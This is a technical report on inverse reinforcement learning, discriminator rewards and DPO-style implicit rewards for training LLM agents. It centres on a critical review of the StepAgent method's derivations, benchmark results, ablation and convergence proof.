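# Implicit Rewards and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Training LLM Agents

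## Background: agents, rewards and ways to infer a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour, usually an expert's, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. Researchers now use both to train agents built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent acts by generating text that runs a search, clicks a button or calls another program. It then reads the result and acts again.

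An LLM agent often gets a single score after dozens of actions, and in many tasks it gets none. The methods in this report infer a reward for each action from an expert's actions, from the agent's own successes and failures, or from shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to its own output. The last kind of reward is called implicit because no program outputs it as a score. It is calculated by comparing the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to the same action.

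### An agent as a policy

Online shopping is a convenient small example. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a store with 1.18 million real products and includes 12,087 written instructions. One instruction is to buy a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page, types a query and opens an item from the results. It may read the description and go back before selecting options such as colour and size. Pressing "Buy" ends the attempt. The store is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same page.

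Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, write tasks like this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice by an agent that sees only part of its situation. (In the store, the agent never sees the list of product attributes that the scoring program uses.) At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here a web page, and produces an action $a_t$. Its state is simply the record so far:

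$$s_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The product of these probabilities over all the steps is the probability of the agent's whole sequence of actions, given the web pages it encounters.

Each action is a string of tokens, so we can describe the process at the level of tokens or of whole steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, separates the two. At the token level, the next state is the old text plus one token. At the step level, the next state also depends on the environment's response, which may be unpredictable. An action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so many of the formulas below work at either level.

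WebShop pays a reward only at "Buy":

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (black and blue) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Suppose the agent leaves rain out of its query, opens a soft-soled sneaker at 80 dollars that is not waterproof, and buys it without selecting a colour. It earns (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

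### Why one score at the end is not enough

That 0.5 comes from two mistakes, one in the query and one just before the purchase, but the number alone is not enough to identify either one. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment.

Many training algorithms do not try to solve this problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models, samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, after rescaling, is the attempt's advantage, and GRPO applies it to every token the agent wrote. If the average was 0.7, every action in the sneaker attempt gets the same advantage of −0.2 before rescaling, so the sensible click on the product description is penalized as much as the careless query. Zhang gives the example of a longer task in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets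 the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Enough attempts will resolve this problem, since good steps appear more often in high-scoring trajectories than bad ones do. But it takes many attempts, and longer trajectories require more. According to Zhang, agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

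One could instead measure a step's contribution directly by restoring the store to the moment before the action, substituting a different action, letting the agent finish, and comparing the final scores. Zhang shows that the average of such comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect, provided that the restored state is the same and the rest of the procedure does not change. Meeting these conditions is fairly easy in a simulated store but may be impossible on a live website with changing stock. Zhang also proves that when something hidden affects the outcome, the text record alone can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Deng and colleagues note that playing each branch through to its final reward is slow and hard to run in parallel, and that having human annotators judge a single step's contribution is difficult and expensive.

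### Where a reward comes from, and what form it takes

Rewards differ in origin and in form, two separate distinctions that are easily confused. People specify a designed reward, whereas a training procedure learns an inferred reward from behaviour or comparisons. A rule or a scoring model outputs an explicit reward as a number, while an implicit reward has no scoring output of its own.

The WebShop formula is designed and explicit, as is an answer checker, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the key or runs tests on code. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. It is explicit because it outputs a number, but it is inferred because nobody specified what it should count as good. A log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under one policy and its probability under a reference policy. It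 is implicit, and it is also inferred when the difference between the two policies came from training on demonstrations or comparisons. A reward can therefore be learned without being implicit, although papers sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which no reward function is given. The states are texts, the actions are tokens, and each transition appends a token to the text. The reward must be inferred because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. They add that records of behaviour also help when a reward rule exists but rarely yields a reward. Winning at Go is well defined, for example, but random play almost never wins against a decent opponent, and the Go program AlphaGo started by learning from human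 games.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The obvious way to use a record of an expert's actions is to copy them. Behavioural cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning for language models, raises the probability of each expert action in the state where the expert took it. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that its weakness is compounding error. If a cloned shopping agent opens the wrong item, it lands on a web page that no demonstration covers, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. A reward function, if we could recover one, would also apply to those unfamiliar states.

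Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They begin by characterising every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, that the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards. If the expert takes action $a_1$ in $s$, then for every other action $a$

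$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in $s'$. In words, the expert's action must lead to places at least as good, on average, as any alternative would. Many rewards pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell add a preference for rewards that set the expert's policy as far apart as possible from others. That turns the search into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

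Real experts are not optimal, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard condition with a probability. In a deterministic environment, their model gives a path $\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\zeta)}$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the reward of the whole path and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Inferior paths remain possible, only rarer. Among all the distributions that match the expert's average behaviour, this one has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no preference which the data do not require.

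The reward here is a weighted sum of features that people choose in advance. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, to model 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Training compares the drivers' feature counts with the counts the model predicts. If the drivers cover more interstate miles than predicted, the weight on interstate miles goes up, and training stops when the counts match. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival IRL model gave 77.7%, so the gain over other ways of inferring a reward was small.

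Taking logarithms of the formula above gives $R(\zeta) = \log P(\zeta) + \log Z$, so the reward of a path equals its log-probability up to a constant. Implicit rewards for language models are based on nearly the same identity.

### Matching the expert with a discriminator

Older IRL algorithms are expensive. Each time they adjust the reward they have to work out afresh how an agent would behave under it, which means solving an RL problem inside the loop. Ho and Ermon asked whether one could skip the reward and go straight to the policy. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which in the normalised form that Deng and colleagues adopt is

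$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\big[P(s_0 = s) + \gamma\,P(s_1 = s) + \gamma^2\,P(s_2 = s) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $P(s_t = s)$ is the chance that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The occupancy measure is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1 (Ho and Ermon leave it out). The value at "item page, choose colour" is high for a buyer who always checks the colour before paying and zero for one who never does.

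Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Ho and Ermon prove that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then RL on the inferred reward, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. In effect, IRL therefore matches occupancy measures. Exact matching would be a bad idea in practice, though, because an expert's record is finite and the agent would have to avoid every state and action missing from it.

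Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent to approximately match an expert's behavior by repeating three steps. First, the current policy acts in the environment to produce trajectories. Next, a discriminator $D(s,a)$ learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. Finally, an RL update makes the agent more likely to take actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

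The best possible discriminator has a simple form, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out for image generators. Fix one pair $(s,a)$, and let $p$ be the expert's density there and $q$ the agent's. The discriminator's training objective at that point is $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, and hence

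$$D = \frac{p}{p+q} = \frac{\text{expert density}}{\text{expert density} + \text{agent density}}$$

With an expert density of 0.6 and an agent density of 0.2, $D = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. If the agent's density rises to 0.6, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than guess. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) writes GAIL's discriminator this way, with high values for the expert. Ho and Ermon's paper reverses the labels, and this difference is a common source of sign errors. With the labels used here, their reward for the agent is $-\log(1-D)$, which is 1.39 in the first case and 0.69 once the densities match. The odds $D/(1-D)$ equal the density ratio $p/q$, which is 3 in the first case. The discriminator's log-odds are therefore also a log-ratio, but of densities instead of two policies' probabilities.

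GAIL did well from few demonstrations on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it reached expert performance with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as ordinary RL had needed to train the experts from the true reward. This is a serious drawback for an LLM agent, because every step requires a model call.

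Whether GAIL counts as IRL is disputed. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says it does not fully count, because it does not recover the reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also warns that its learned rewards may not correspond to a true one. The example above supports both points, since the value for the same action dropped from 0.75 to 0.5 because the agent had changed, although the task and the expert had not. A discriminator's output is useful for training because it measures the remaining gap between the agent and the expert, but it is not a lasting description of the task.

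### How a log-ratio becomes a reward

The implicit reward comes out of an objective that most work on training language models from human preferences already used. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $r(x,y)$ some reward. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The penalty keeps the model near its reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Without it, the policy could drift to strange responses on which a learned reward is no longer accurate.

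Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation, which is short. Put both terms under one average and divide by $-\beta$, so that maximising becomes minimising:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new policy by tilting the reference policy towards high reward:

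$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the tilted policy $\pi^*$ is optimal. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ is Ziebart and colleagues' distribution over paths.

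Usually one reads that formula from left to right: given a reward, here is the best policy. It can also go the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

For an agent, the state replaces the prompt and the action replaces the response. Suppose the shopping agent is on the right item page and considers two actions, "select black and blue" with reward 1 and "buy now" with reward 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted policy gives them about 0.65 and 0.35. The log-ratios times $\beta$ are then $0.5\log(0.65/0.2) \approx 0.59$ and $0.5\log(0.35/0.8) \approx -0.41$. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, and adding $\beta\log Z \approx 0.41$ recovers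 the rewards of 1 and 0. The change in probability between the two policies therefore reveals the reward, while the reference probabilities alone would rank the wrong action first.

The identity is exact only for a policy that fully optimises the objective, and real training stops short of that. The prompt term is also hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Without it, the log-ratio can rank two actions in the same state but cannot show whether one state is better than another. The missing term does not affect the optimal policy, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences between responses and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a log-ratio can represent any reward up to such a difference. The derivation does not depend on where the reward came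 from. If it came from an answer checker, the log-ratio of a perfectly trained policy would match the checker's scores, shifted by the prompt term.

### Direct preference optimization

Before 2023, training on preferences usually took two stages: fit an explicit reward model to human choices between pairs of responses, then run RL against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on the identity, merges the two stages. It starts from Bradley–Terry, a standard model of pairwise choice, in which people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response.

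Only the difference of two rewards enters, and both responses answer the same prompt. So when one substitutes the log-ratio form, the awkward $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

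Here $h(y)$, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward of response $y$ under the current policy. Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the current implicit reward puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. The algorithm needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy during training.

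DPO matched or beat RL with an explicit reward model in tests on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These tests covered only single responses, and applying DPO to agents takes some care. The prompt term cancels only between actions taken in the same state, and two shopping attempts are in different states as soon as their first actions differ. Comparing whole attempts from a shared starting point avoids this problem in a deterministic store, but it again gives only one judgement for the entire trajectory. Stochastic environments need a further argument. A natural alternative is to compare an expert's action with the agent's own action in the same state.

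### Two meanings of "reflection"

Several papers on LLM agents call such a comparison, and the training that follows it, "reflection", a word that already had a quite different meaning.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, receives a verdict, and then writes a critique of its attempt. The critique is stored in a memory, usually of one to three entries, which is added to the prompt for the next try. After the sneaker failure, the agent might write that it should mention rain in the query and select the colour before buying. This is credit assignment in words, since the agent identifies the steps at fault. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent with this memory completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, whereas the same agent without it stopped improving after six or seven. The model's weights never change, so the agent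 loses the benefit of a critique once it is removed from the prompt. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to judge its own work and has no formal guarantee of success.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, use "reflection" to mean a change to the model's weights. They borrow the term from a theory of how novices become experts through observation, practice and reflection. Their agent produces its own action at each point of an expert's trajectory, and training updates the weights by comparing its action with the expert's. The agent need not write a critique, and the change stays in the policy.

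Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, sort earlier work by whether reflection happens at inference time, with the parameters unchanged, or during training. They argue that written self-critique has a weakness because it comes from the same policy that failed. When a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, the critique rarely contradicts it. Their own method combines the two kinds of reflection. A model generates a corrected attempt with a written lesson in its prompt. The training example keeps the attempt but omits the lesson, so the policy learns to act as if the lesson were still in the prompt.

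## StepAgent: comparing an agent with an expert at every step

Deng and colleagues built StepAgent on their idea of reflection, in which an agent learns by comparing its actions with an expert's. Nobody has to score the steps, and the agent can learn from a task without finishing it. Deng and colleagues posted the work in November 2024 and revised it that December for the 2025 Web Conference.

StepAgent is easiest to understand as a change to two methods from earlier in 2024, SPIN and ETO. Both train a language model to prefer an expert's output to its own by comparing complete outputs.

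### Predecessors that compare complete outputs

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a set of answers. The model answers the same prompts, and a DPO-style loss treats the original answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. Nobody judges which answer is better; the model's answer is rejected only because the model wrote it. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

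With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with smaller gains each round. Chen and colleagues prove that training stops changing the model when its answers have the same distribution as the original ones and, for a suitable $\beta$, only then. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces that distribution exactly. They acknowledge that, as a consequence, a fixed set of demonstrations limits how much the model can learn.

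Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied a similar loss to agents but used the environment's scores to determine which trajectory is preferred. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), first clones the expert. The agent then attempts every training task, and ETO pairs its trajectory with the expert's only when their final scores differ. DPO on these pairs raises the probability of the better trajectory as a whole relative to the worse one.

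With Llama-2-7B, ETO raised the average WebShop reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it raised the score from 53.0 to 65.0. Song and colleagues say ETO's main weakness is that it treats the agent as wrong from its first action, when the agent may have gone wrong only halfway through. Like GRPO, it therefore penalizes good steps along with bad ones.

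### Inspection: the agent acts from the expert's position

StepAgent compares the agent with the expert one action at a time. In the first stage, which Deng and colleagues call inspection, they turn each expert trajectory of $n$ steps into $n$ records of increasing length. Each record runs from the start of the trajectory through one expert action. The agent reads everything before that action and writes its own.

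Suppose the expert buys the sneaker in four steps: it searches for a waterproof black-and-blue sneaker with a soft sole, opens an item, selects the colour and buys. The agent practises each step separately. At the third step, it sees the expert's query and item page, and might choose "buy now" without selecting a colour. This action is paired with the expert's, "select black and blue". At the fourth step, the colour is already selected, whatever the agent did at the third, so no mistake carries over to the next step.

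The 1,938 WebShop demonstrations average 4.9 turns, so one pass produces roughly 9,500 pairs. The environment never executes the agent's actions, so the model can generate all of them in parallel. GAIL, by contrast, needs complete attempts by the current policy before each update.

### The implicit variant: a preference loss on single actions

The second stage, reflection, has two versions. StepAgent-Implicit applies the DPO loss to each pair, treating the expert's action as preferred and the agent's as rejected. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward of the expert's action minus that of the agent's. Both actions are taken in the same state, as DPO requires, and the reference policy starts as a copy of the agent.

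Suppose that, partway through training, the expert's action is 1.5 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the agent's action is 0.8 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards are $0.5\log 1.5 \approx 0.20$ and $0.5\log 0.8 \approx -0.11$. The gap is 0.31, $\sigma(0.31)$ is about 0.58, and the loss is $-\log 0.58 \approx 0.55$, down from 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were 1. The next update still pushes the two log-probabilities apart, but with a weight of about 0.21 instead of the initial 0.25.

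The loss depends only on the quotient of the two ratios. Ratios of 0.75 and 0.4 therefore give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.8, although in the first case the expert's action would have lost a quarter of its probability. That probability would go to actions that neither the expert nor the agent took. This is a danger for agents because in most states few of the possible actions are right.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by adding an ordinary supervised loss on successful trajectories. Removing that term lowered the WebShop score from 71.3 to 61.8 and the score on a database-query task from 61.3 to 31.7. StepAgent's loss has no such safeguard, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

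### The inverse variant: a discriminator as the reward

StepAgent-Inverse takes its reward from a discriminator, as GAIL does. $D(s,a)$ is again high for the expert's actions, and the reward is $\log D(s,a)$. StepAgent-Inverse updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

On the sneaker's item page, suppose the expert selects the colour 90% of the time and buys at once 10% of the time, while the agent does so 30% and 70% of the time. Both act from the same state, so the best discriminator depends on these probabilities alone:

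- For "select black and blue", $D = 0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 0.75$ and the reward is $\log 0.75 \approx -0.29$.
- For "buy now", $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.7) = 0.125$ and the reward is $\log 0.125 \approx -2.08$.

Both rewards are negative, but PPO uses advantages, which here are each action's reward minus the agent's average reward in this state. That average is about −1.54, so selecting the colour has an advantage of about +1.25 and buying at once has an advantage of about −0.54. Once the agent also selects the colour 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both actions and both advantages are zero.

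The formulas that Deng and colleagues print would not produce this behaviour. Ho and Ermon train the discriminator to maximise the average of $\log D$ over the agent's actions plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the expert's. As printed for StepAgent, both averages run over the agent's actions. That objective is largest when $D = 0.5$ everywhere, which would make the reward constant. The second average should almost certainly be over the expert's actions.

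Correcting it exposes a second problem. In this form, $D$ is high for the agent's actions, so Ho and Ermon minimize $\log D$ as a cost, but StepAgent's algorithm maximizes it as a reward. In the example, $D$ would be 0.25 for selecting the colour and 0.875 for buying at once, so the agent would learn to buy sooner. The trained agents improved, so the code presumably makes $D$ high for the expert's actions, as in the calculation above.

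Deng and colleagues also use terminology loosely, calling the discriminator an "implicit reward model" when they introduce it and later crediting its results to "explicit rewards". Under this report's definitions, the discriminator is an explicit, inferred reward model.

### Why the two variants resemble each other

In the sneaker example the discriminator's odds, $D/(1-D)$, are 3 for selecting the colour and 1/7 for buying at once. These are the expert's probabilities divided by the agent's. The preference loss leads to the same ratios. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that minimises it when the reference policy is also the author of the rejected outputs. For actions in a state, with $\pi_e$ as the expert's policy, their result reads

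$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = \log\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \text{a constant for each state}$$

The left side is the implicit reward, and the right side is the log-odds of an ideal discriminator between the expert and the old agent. With unlimited data and complete training, the implicit and inverse variants would therefore rank the actions in a state the same way. They differ in how they estimate the ranking and how strongly they push the policy towards it.

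### Results on seven datasets

Deng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on seven datasets. Four are WebShop, ScienceWorld, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and Mind2Web, where the model sees a web page and a list of earlier actions and picks the next one. The other three, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, contain questions that take several searches to answer. For these three, GPT-4 generated the expert trajectories, and the researchers kept only those whose final answer matched the key. An answer checker therefore helped select the demonstrations, although reflection doesn't use one.

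All the methods in the comparison began from the same supervised fine-tuning. The scores for Llama-3-8B, out of 100, were:

| Dataset | Test tasks | Fine-tuning only | ETO | StepAgent-Implicit | StepAgent-Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Mind2Web | 912 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 241 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 67.8 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
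| HotpotQA | 500 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 500 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | 30.6 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 34.1 |

Both variants beat ETO on every dataset with both models, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Inverse beat Implicit in nine of the fourteen comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points. Deng and colleagues attribute this advantage to the clearer target that an explicit reward provides. But the difference is too small to need an explanation, and the shared target derived above suggests that the two variants should perform about equally.

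The StepAgent paper gives no error bars and does not state how many training runs produced each number. On ALFWorld, one task is worth 0.75 points, so Inverse's lead over ETO is fewer than four tasks. With 134 tasks and a success rate near 75%, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.7 points. Comparing methods on the same tasks removes some of this noise, but we can't tell how much without the individual results. The HotpotQA score of 38.1 must be an average over several runs or come from a number of questions other than 500, because 38.1% of 500 is 190.5. More recent work often reports these details more clearly. *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, for example, gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds for ALFWorld and WebShop.

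Still, luck with the test tasks is unlikely to explain fourteen wins out of fourteen. A weak baseline is a more likely problem, and there is some evidence of one. Song and colleagues also ran ETO on Mistral-7B, with WebShop and ScienceWorld test sets of the same sizes. Their fine-tuned starting model scored 60.1 on WebShop and 52.2 on ScienceWorld, almost the same as the 60.1 and 52.0 of StepAgent's starting model. Their ETO then reached 66.2 and 62.5, but the ETO in the StepAgent comparison reached only 64.1 and 56.5. StepAgent's best scores with Mistral-7B were 66.5 and 59.7, which are 0.3 points above the original ETO result on WebShop and 2.8 points below it on ScienceWorld.

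It is also unclear which procedure produced the SPIN baseline's scores. Deng and colleagues describe SPIN as adding the agent's successful trajectories to the expert data, but SPIN uses the model's own outputs as the rejected examples.

WebShop scores have since risen well above this range. In *TAPO* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average score of 75.8 with GRPO alone, and 81.2 with an additional training objective. These agents practised in the store, which StepAgent's reflection stage does not require. Where such practice is easy and the store supplies a score, StepAgent's main advantage matters less.

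### What the ablation compares

Deng and colleagues tested whether step rewards cause the improvement by varying the rewards used to train StepAgent-Inverse on Llama-3-8B. On WebShop, it scored 67.6 with step rewards alone, 65.7 with only the environment's final reward, and 68.0 with both. Across the seven datasets, adding the final reward to the step rewards raised scores by 0 to 1.1 points.

However, the "final reward only" row has the same scores as the ETO row in the main results on all seven datasets. ETO applies DPO to whole trajectories and uses neither a discriminator nor PPO. If the row is ETO, the comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

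The accompanying text does not match the table either. According to the text, removing the step rewards lowers the score from 68.0 to 67.2 on WebShop and from 64.8 to 63.6 on ScienceWorld. The table lists the lower scores as 65.7 and 62.5. The 67.2 and 63.6 are the scores of StepAgent-Implicit, which still uses step-level comparisons.

The main results support step rewards more directly than the ablation does. One baseline starts from the same fine-tuned model as StepAgent-Inverse but runs PPO with the environment's final reward instead of the discriminator's reward. It scored 63.2 on WebShop, 55.0 on ScienceWorld and 67.9 on ALFWorld, barely above fine-tuning alone. Inverse beat it by 3.7 to 9.1 points on the seven datasets. However, the two set-ups also differ in where the agent acts, since Inverse acts from the expert's states and the baseline makes its own complete attempts. PPO with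 a final reward is also notoriously unstable on such tasks. When Song and colleagues tried it on ALFWorld, the score on unfamiliar tasks fell from 67.2 to 29.1.

### Which part of the expert's behaviour the agent matches

Deng and colleagues present StepAgent-Inverse as a way to match the expert's occupancy measure, the share of time spent in each combination of state and action. In GAIL, the discriminator can measure how the agent's occupancy differs from the expert's because the agent's examples come from its own attempts. If the agent tends to open irrelevant item pages, those pages appear among its examples, and the discriminator learns to give them lower scores.

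StepAgent's discriminator never receives such pages as input. The states in both sets of examples come from the expert, so only the actions can differ. The method therefore matches the expert's actions only at states the expert visited.

The two goals coincide if the match is perfect. An agent that copied the expert's probabilities exactly in every state the expert can reach would never leave those states, and its occupancy measure would equal the expert's. With small errors the goals differ, because a departure from the expert's behaviour can put the agent in a state that no training pair covers. If the agent departs at 5% of steps, about 23% of five-step shopping attempts contain a departure, as do about 51% of ScienceWorld attempts that last 14 steps, the average length of the demonstrations there.

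This is the compounding error of behavioural cloning, and the discriminator does not fix it here. In GAIL, Ho and Ermon credit an action with the discriminator's output for all the later steps of the same attempt, so an action gets less credit if it leads to situations unlike the expert's. In StepAgent each exercise ends after one action, so there are no later steps to count. An agent that opens the wrong item learns that the expert would have opened another one, but not how to recover from the mistake.

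WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld all grade complete attempts, so the test scores show that the trained policies can nevertheless handle states they reach through their own actions. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld test tasks are also variations that the agent did not see in training. But supervised fine-tuning trains on the same expert states and already scores 67.8 on ALFWorld, so much of this ability comes from the language model and the demonstrations. Measuring how much a step reward helps after a mistake would require starting agents from states where a mistake has already happened.

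### What the convergence proof assumes

Deng and colleagues claim to prove that, after several iterations of StepAgent, the agent's occupancy measure comes close to the expert's. Their one stated assumption is that the two loss functions are bounded and Lipschitz continuous (a small change in the input can change the output only by a proportionate amount). From this they conclude that gradient descent leads to a local minimum.

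The preference loss grows without limit as the agent's action becomes more favoured over the expert's, and $\log D$ has no lower limit as $D$ approaches zero. Restricting the probabilities could bound both, but a policy at a local minimum still need not resemble the expert's. For the inverse variant, it is doubtful that a minimum is even the right concept, because the policy and the discriminator optimize the same objective in opposite directions.

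For StepAgent-Implicit, the proof restates the derivation of DPO and then claims that the loss is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence. But the divergence in that derivation measures distance from the reference policy, and the proof doesn't convert it into a distance from the expert. For StepAgent-Inverse, the proof relies on GAIL's link between the discriminator's loss and the distance between occupancy measures, and that link requires the agent's own attempts. The proof also uses $D$ as the reward in the policy gradient, while the algorithm uses $\log D$.

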